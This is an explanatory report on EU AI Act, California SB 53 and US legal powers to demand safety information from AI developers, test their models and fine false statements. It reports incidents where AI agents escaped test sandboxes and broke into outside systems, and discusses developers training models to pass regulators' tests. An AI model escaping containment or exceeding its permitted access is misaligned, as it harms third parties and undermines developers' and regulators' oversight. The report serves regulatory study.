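# Legal powers to make AI developers disclose safety information, and penalties for false safety statements

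## Why regulators depend on what AI developers tell them

Laws in the European Union and California require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they test those models and manage their risks, and impose financial penalties for false disclosures. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission enforces those rules through its AI Office. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but older federal laws against lying to the government, deceiving consumers and misleading investors also apply to AI companies.

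Under all of these laws, regulators want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, but the company that trained the model holds most of the evidence.

### What a computing threshold shows

Legislators in both places used training compute to decide which models deserve attention. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications (floating-point operations) used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one NVIDIA A100, a processor built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly a thousand A100s running for a year to reach the AI Act's threshold, and ten thousand to reach SB 53's.

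Compute is useful as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily. It also tends to rise with capability, and a compute threshold leaves out small firms because large training runs are expensive.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk and adds to its provider's duties. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that class, and a provider above the threshold may argue that its model does not belong there. SB 53 has no such flexibility. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than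 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Neither number shows whether a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, because some models above a threshold give little cause for concern and some below it could do serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the harm it may do. On that reasoning, a compute threshold can justify a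 closer look but should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The AI Act's drafters seem to have thought the same. Recital 111, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an "initial threshold" and calls for benchmarks of model capability to supplement it.

Developers can also reach a given capability with less training than they once needed by spending more computing power when the model is used (inference). The model can reason through longer chains of steps, or generate many answers to one question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. Such a model would fall below both thresholds. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but neither law counts inference.

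Regulators rely on developers even for the figure for how much compute a model was trained with. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for classification as a systemic-risk model, or of learning that it will. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures the companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's view that external verifiability is one of the advantages of compute, because cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates them as usable today. But the records do not cover a developer that trains in its own data centres, and none of the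 three governments had built a check on top of them. California's legislators evidently saw the problem, since they told the Department of Technology to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### What the developer holds

A regulator can therefore use a threshold to decide which companies to question, but most of the answers are in the companies' own records, starting with their test results. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or give expert help with a biological weapon. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file that includes the testing process and results, though some open-source releases are exempt. For models with systemic risk, *Article 55*,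 as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to carry out the evaluations themselves, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company being assessed thus designs the tests and judges the results.

Developers also publish documents describing their own precautions. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Outsiders can seldom see whether staff follow the framework. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, summarise tests and safeguards, and SB 53 accepts them as a way to meet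 its reporting duty. Readers see the developer's summary but not the underlying data.

Some of the most useful information is about things the public never sees. Companies use new models internally before release, sometimes for months, and never release some of them. They also keep logs of incidents, such as a model breaking out of its closed test environment (a "sandbox"). In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents. She said both companies had filed the incident reports the AI Act requires (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press.

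Access to the model itself, the only item that is not a record, lets a regulator run tests that the developer did not choose. The regulator can send queries to the model or, better still, inspect its source code.

A regulated company knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call an information asymmetry. The direct remedy is verification, which means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party that made it. Examples include repeating a developer's tests on the model and comparing the developer's compute figure with its cloud provider's bills. Reading the developer's test report closely is not verification, even when the reader is an expert.

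### Four legal tools

Legislators have four tools for dealing with the asymmetry, and people often confuse them.

A standing duty obliges a company to publish, report or keep information without being asked. Most of the information the AI Act requires stays in the provider's files until the AI Office requests it. The main exceptions are a public summary of the training content and, for models with systemic risk, incident reports to the AI Office. SB 53 requires companies to publish much more, so employees, rivals and researchers can compare it with what they know. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

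A power to demand documents lets the regulator choose what information to ask for. Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives the Commission this power. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The regulator still receives the company's own account, though staff may have written some of the material before they expected a regulator to read it.

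Of the four powers, only testing the model, which the European Commission can do under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, amounts to verification in the strict sense.

A penalty for false or missing information changes what a company has reason to say when one of the other tools, or its own publicity, leads it to speak, but it doesn't produce information by itself. Article 101 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as refusals to give access to the model. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

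| Legal tool | EU AI Act | SB 53 | General US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty to publish or report | Yes: technical file, training summary, incident reports | Yes: published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | None specific to AI safety; listed companies must disclose material risks to investors |
| Power to demand documents | Yes | None in the statute | Yes, within an agency's own investigations |
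| Power to test the model | Yes | None in the statute | None specific to AI models |
| Penalty for false or missing information | Yes | Yes, against large frontier developers only | Yes for false statements; for silence, mostly where a duty to speak exists |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

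The gaps in the SB 53 column are easy to miss because people commonly describe the law as "trust but verify". The statute itself gives no state body the power to test a model or demand the records behind a published claim. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, employees can take concerns to the Attorney General, and the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 adds a standing duty backed by a penalty, and it leaves existing law in place, so the state keeps whatever investigative powers it already had. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes in its summary an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That may be a fair account of the approach, but the summary also says that California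 will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model. The British AI Security Institute had by then tested Mythos directly, although no statute obliges developers to cooperate with it. A government can therefore get access by agreement without a legal power to demand it, but the company can then withdraw that access.

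### The argument for relying on penalties

Testing is the most informative of these tools and also the most demanding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of outside experts who could test such models as smaller still. A penalty needs far fewer people, at least if it works, because a threat that keeps companies honest rarely has to be carried out. That makes it tempting to let the penalty do the work of the tests. The case for doing so is an argument with four premises:

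1. A developer knows the truth about its model.
2. If it lies to the regulator, the lie will probably be found out.
3. The penalty exceeds the gain from lying.
4. Developers respond to that calculation.
5. Therefore a regulator that cannot check may rely on what it is told.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are about honesty. If they hold, lying is against a company's interests, and a company that recognises this will tell the regulator what it believes. The regulator also needs premise 1, because a developer that misunderstands its own model will misinform the regulator in good faith, and no penalty for lying will prevent that. Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon already cast some doubt on premise 1. She said the Commission's picture was incomplete partly because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are doing.

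The difficulty with premise 2 is that the argument is meant for a regulator that cannot check developers' claims, and checking is one of the main ways to catch a lie. If the government does not test the models, a lie has to be discovered some other way, through an employee who talks, a journalist, a rival's engineers, or an accident that shows the published account to be wrong. How often and how soon that happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between false claims about a model that millions of people use and those about one that never leaves the company.

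Premises 3 and 4 depend on amounts of money and on how companies make decisions under competition. For a company with billions in revenue, a fine capped at $1 million is a very different threat from one capped at 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Even a large fine deters only if the people who approve a statement consider it when they sign. The next sections describe the legal tools and then test each premise.

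## The power to demand documents and answers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the market. The Commission may ask for the documentation a provider must already keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. A request can therefore oblige the company to write new answers to specific questions as well as hand over existing files.

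### From dialogue to formal request

Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act does not define the term, and the office can skip the step. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission FAQ answer, says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient.

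The one legal effect of a structured dialogue is that the invitation restarts the time limit for imposing a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for fines, gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose one. A request for information also restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

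The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. At least a third of the members must authorise the step, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission then decides whether to write to the company. Most members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, so this route lets people outside the Commission's staff point out what is missing from a developer's account. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reported that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but the site did not describe a formal request from the panel.

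Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under the Act, the Commission decides how much time to allow. A provider can ask for more time before the deadline expires, and the Commission weighs the reasons against any harm to its investigation.

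The provider or its representative must answer. For a company, that means the people whom the law or the company's statutes authorise to act for it. Lawyers may send the answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for it. The company can be fined if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, even if outside lawyers wrote it.

Article 91 applies only to the provider. The Commission cannot use it to ask an outside firm that ran a safety test, or a cloud company that hosted the test, for its own records. The article also does not let the Commission interview engineers or search offices. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, gave the AI Office those powers over some AI systems in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They cover finished products such as chatbots when the same company makes the product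 and the underlying model. The office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. It is an open question whether inspecting a chatbot could also give them records about the model inside it.

### What the Commission can fine

Article 101 penalises both failing to comply with an Article 91 request and giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to one. These three terms cover different faults. A company that reports a test it never ran has given an incorrect answer. If it lists four escapes from a test environment when its logs record five, the answer is incomplete. If it writes that a model failed a hacking test but omits that the testers had switched off the model's tools, the answer is misleading even if every word is true.

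Under Article 101, the Commission must also find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so it does not have to prove that anyone lied. It can fine a company if executives approve an answer without asking the team that ran the tests and the answer turns out to be wrong. Several American laws on false statements require proof of a guilty state of mind, known as scienter, which is much harder to prove from outside a company. A provider that checked properly and still got something wrong should not be fined, because Article 101 does not impose liability without fault.

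Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The reply must also be correct, complete and not misleading. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of information that later proves false.

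The Act is less clear about false information that a company volunteers in a dialogue before any request. Article 101 covers a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" without specifying that the information must answer a request. Read literally, it would cover a misleading presentation at an informal meeting. But the words directly follow the reference to Article 91, and a company would argue that they apply only to answers to requests. The Commission can avoid the argument by repeating the question in a formal request, which is one reason to send requests even to companies that cooperate.

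### The first requests

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask for information but not require it. That spring, Virkkunen said requests for information "will become mandatory" once the office's full powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By then the office had spent most of a year in voluntary dialogues.

In July, shortly before the change, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its AI model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

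The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

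Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to unnamed developers, including the makers of some of the most advanced models, and concerned model security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked how they complied with EU copyright law and told them to provide the missing summaries. Borak reports that the 30-odd companies were also asked about safety and security. Mätzler's description of general requests, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, would explain both accounts. Either way, the figure of 30 is a poor measure of how widely the Commission was asking about dangerous capabilities, because on Mondaq's account most of those companies were only late with a copyright document.

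A Commission spokesman would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients in August, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on the Ukrainian site Kurs. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left some providers out because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months.

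In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be inadequate. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, attributes this account to Euronews and notes that her own outlet had not verified it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek also reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Virkkunen's remark in Lisbon that month about further questions is consistent with the number of requests, but the date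 has no similar support.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can ask questions without opening proceedings, so opening them would matter mainly because it can lead to a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act earlier by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes an initial finding that a provider has broken the rules and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

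Because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, the AI Office knew what to ask. Article 91 is much less useful for an incident that no one has mentioned, since the Commission must specify the information it wants. It could ask for a list of all incidents, but it would then have to rely on the company to make the list complete.

### Whether a company may ignore a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". That phrase has a settled meaning elsewhere in EU law. Under the competition rules and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission can either send a company a simple request or issue a formal decision ordering it to answer. A company does not have to answer a simple request. The Commission can fine it for a false reply, but it can fine the company for not replying only after a formal decision.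 If the AI Act worked the same way, a developer with something to hide could have ignored the August request without legal risk.

For general-purpose models, Article 91 of the AI Act obliges the provider to supply the information requested, and Article 101 makes failure to do so punishable. Neither article makes the duty depend on a formal decision. The Digital Omnibus added simple requests to the Act in a new Article 75a, under which the AI Office must tell the recipient that it has no obligation to reply. But that article covers AI systems, and the Omnibus left Articles 91 and 101 unchanged. The implementing regulation doesn't mention simple requests either, though it does provide for a formal decision when the Commission wants access to a model. Mondaq also limits voluntary requests to AI systems.

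| | Request about a model (Article 91) | Simple request about a system (Article 75a) | Decision about a system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine silence? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it fine a false answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it add a daily penalty until the company answers? | No clear power | No | Yes |

So the Commission can fine a provider for not replying to an Article 91 request, whatever the title on the letter. The provider could argue that the title and the warning in the letter led it to believe it need not reply. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn only about fines for wrong answers, and its wording closely follows the rule on simple requests in the Digital Services Act. The argument would probably succeed if the letter said that a reply was voluntary. Otherwise it looks weak, because Article 101 plainly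 allows fines for silence, even when it is only negligent. No court has decided the point, and the Commission could remove the doubt by warning about silence in future requests.

The last row of the table may matter more in practice, because a daily penalty puts steady pressure on a company that is stalling. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when listing what the Commission must consider in setting an amount, and the implementing regulation sets time limits for them, but Article 101 does not list any conduct for which the Commission may impose them. So if a company does not answer a question about a model, the Commission seems able to impose only a single fine, at the end of a procedure that takes at least months.

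### Models still in testing

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during tests, lawyers quickly objected that the AI Act does not apply to testing. The Act's text offers considerable support for that objection. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) describes Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and Recital 97, which says the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

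A Commission official said, in an answer Punto Informatico published in Italian, that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. The official added that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied anything. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and the developers meant to keep these cybersecurity tests inside a closed environment.

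The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that Article 55 only covers models that meet the Act's definition, and that a model still in the laboratory does not. That reply would fail for any model already on sale at the time of the test. Both companies also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reduce risks and report incidents. Signing the code can't extend the law, but the Commission must take commitments under it into account when it sets a fine.

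The dispute affects the Commission's power to ask questions as well as its power to punish. The Commission may demand only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, so a company that believes its tests fall outside the Act might refuse to discuss them. But the Commission cannot tell whether the exemption applies until it knows which models took part, whether the company had already released them, and where the agents went. A court would probably allow such questions even if it later decided that the Act did not cover the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the requests without giving up the right to contest any fine.

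The transition period similarly limits enforcement, because the Commission would struggle to accuse a company of breaching duties that do not yet bind it. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication.

### Secrets, lawyers and admissions

A company cannot use trade secrets as a reason to refuse to answer the Commission, but the AI Act requires the Commission to keep such material, including source code, confidential. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the implementing regulation lets the Commission require a company to identify its secrets, justify each claim and supply a version of the material without them. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

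Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive records, but it makes false answers harder to catch. Rivals and former employees will not see a confidential reply to the AI Office, so the office has to detect any false statements without their help.

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation contains a rule on legal privilege, the protection for communications between a client and a lawyer. Any protection would have to come from the case law of the EU courts, which developed it in competition cases. In *AM & S Europe* (1982) the Court of Justice protected communications with independent lawyers qualified in a member state, when the client sought advice for its defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010) it refused to extend the protection to lawyers whom the company employs. American law protects communications with in-house lawyers too. If an American developer asks its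 legal department to investigate why an agent escaped, the resulting report might be privileged in a California court but not protected from a demand by the Commission. The same might be true of a report by an outside firm whose lawyers are qualified only in the United States. When the Commission consulted on the draft regulation, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, put stronger rights of defence first among its requests (CCIA Europe, 2026), but the final text leaves privilege to the courts.

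The EU rule against forced admissions comes from *Orkem* (1989), another competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to answer questions of fact and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force the company to admit the infringement, because proving it is the Commission's job. The Court struck down questions that would have made the company acknowledge its part in fixing prices.

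If the courts apply *Orkem* to the AI Act, as seems likely, the AI Office can ask when staff first noticed that an agent had reached the internet, who decided to continue the test, and which safeguards were switched on. It can also demand the logs and internal messages. It cannot require the company to say whether it failed to assess the risk properly. The Commission can still get most of what it needs, but a company need not volunteer its own judgement that its precautions were inadequate, which may be the most useful information it has.

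### Subpoenas and federal demands in the United States

American officials have no power like Article 91 that is specific to AI models. The closest provision in SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but requires it to keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives no official a right to see the full version, but the rule preserves it for anyone who can obtain it by other means.

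The other means in California is the Attorney General's investigative subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify. The Government Code lets heads of state departments issue these subpoenas while investigating matters within their jurisdiction, before filing any lawsuit. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, so a suspected false statement under that law should be grounds for a subpoena. California has already subpoenaed OpenAI. Attorneys general in most other states have similar powers under consumer protection law.

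If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena of this kind, the Attorney General must ask a superior court to order compliance. The company can argue there that the demand is too broad or falls outside the state's authority. If the court issues the order and the company disobeys it, the court can hold the company in contempt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act, one of its two instruments for obtaining information. The demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have information relevant to a possible violation. The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023, asking how the company tested its models and what it did about false statements they made about real people. A demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that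 may apply to it. In AI safety cases, the FTC therefore usually needs a theory of consumer deception before it can ask, whereas the AI Office needs only a question about compliance. A company that objects must first petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company loses and still does not comply, the FTC must seek an order from a federal district court, and defying that order is contempt.

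Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, including new written answers to its questions, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. This makes it the American power closest to Article 91. In September 2025 the FTC used it to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. If a company does not report, the government can ask a district court to order it to do so. A company that has still not reported 30 days after a notice of default also owes a daily penalty, which the government must sue to collect.

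Judges rarely refuse to enforce these demands. The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), arose from an FTC order for special reports. The Supreme Court asked only whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, whether the demand was definite enough, and whether the information was reasonably relevant. California's courts apply much the same test. In practice, the American and EU systems therefore differ more in time and cost than in principle. An American company can make the government go to court before it faces any substantial penalty for not answering, while the Commission can fine a company itself and leave it to appeal.

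American law protects companies less than EU law does against forced admissions. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, and the Supreme Court has refused since the early twentieth century to extend it to corporations. The FTC can therefore require a developer to answer a question that *Orkem* would bar the European Commission from asking.

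## The power to test a model, and the staff it takes

A reply to a request under Article 91 of the AI Act is still the developer's own account of its model. Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out detailed rules for these examinations, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

### When the AI Office may test

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. If a model carries systemic risk, the office may also evaluate it to investigate that risk at EU level, without first requesting information.

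The Commission can test a model for compliance only when the information the company has supplied is insufficient. A vague reply meets that condition, but a detailed and consistent lie may look sufficient, even though it is the reply that most needs checking. The Commission could argue that information it cannot corroborate is insufficient for judging compliance, and the wording allows that reading, but no court has ruled on it. The problem matters less for the most capable models, because the power to investigate systemic risk does not depend on the quality of the company's answers.

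Article 92 specifically mentions one event that can prompt a risk investigation, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the panel has 60 members and first met shortly before the office's enforcement powers began. The panel's members work outside the AI companies, so they are more likely to notice a danger in a model that anyone can use than in one that is never released.

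Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so an urgent test would require the office to consult it between meetings. Before asking for access, the office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

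### Access to the model

The Act provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send queries to a model, and through other technical means, "including source code". The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The Commission may also ask for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The access can match any level that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission's decision must specify the components it wants and the deadline, and it can set minimum speeds and volumes.

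These levels of access let testers check different things. Through an API, they can see the model's replies but cannot confirm that the model answering is the one the company sells. They can confirm this if they have access to the computers that host the model. With the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and see what it could do for someone who got round its safeguards.

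The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions, work out which risk the Commission was investigating, and train later versions to do well on the same questions.

Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as giving a false answer to a request for information. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusals, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no lower tier. The implementing regulation also forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation, so a company that opened an interface but made it extremely slow would probably be liable too.

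### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. It can choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so the people who raised an alert about a model might also test it.

Experts must be independent of AI companies. To judge this, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. This makes it hard for a company to delay a test by objecting to the experts.

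The independence rule is sensible, but a strict reading would exclude many of the most experienced testers. Developers have decided who may test their unreleased models, so these testers have often gained their experience under contract with a developer. The regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, so the Commission has some room to hire these testers anyway.

### What the Commission can order

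*Article 93*, in the European Commission's official online text, lists the measures that the Commission may request from a provider. It can ask the provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the duty of non-EU companies to appoint a representative in the EU. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to the same maximum as one that refuses access.

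The Commission can request risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A company's own incident report is not enough, however alarming. Article 93 attaches no such condition to restriction or withdrawal, so on its face the Commission could demand these more drastic measures without testing the model. But a court would ask whether withdrawal was proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show that without test results.

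The Commission can still fine a provider for failing to reduce risks under Article 55 even if the Commission has not tested the model, but it would have to prove the failure from documents. An evaluation therefore provides evidence and is also a legal step towards making a company change its safeguards.

Withdrawal works best for models that run on the company's own computers, because the company can cut off EU customers. It achieves much less when anyone can download the weights, because copies already downloaded would keep working.

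A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and close the case, and it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. Commitments appeal to a small office, but someone must still check whether the provider keeps them.

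### No announced evaluation by December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, though one may have begun in private, since the article doesn't require an announcement. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reported the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no test of their models. It also summarised an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

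The AI Office was still working out how to run embedded evaluations, the most intensive kind, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, what qualifications they need, what they may publish, and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work.

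Article 92 would allow only part of this. It lets the Commission obtain employee-level access to a model, but it does not let testers interview staff. Access to models that a company uses only internally would be contested, because it is disputed whether the Act applies before release. A full embedded evaluation would probably need the developer's consent, so it would be of little use against a company with something to hide.

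### Staff and money

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in spring 2026 that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis reported that the two units together had 71 staff when the enforcement powers began, so the second had about 30.

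The Commission plans to add about 40 people to the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. The similar number suggests that these are the same posts. If so, the Commission had not yet filled them, because applications were open until 8 September.

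The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four types of post, and only the technology specialists would run evaluations. The others are legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Initial contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, but the implementing regulation sets no nationality rule for outside experts, so the Commission might be able to use a British or American specialist on a particular evaluation.

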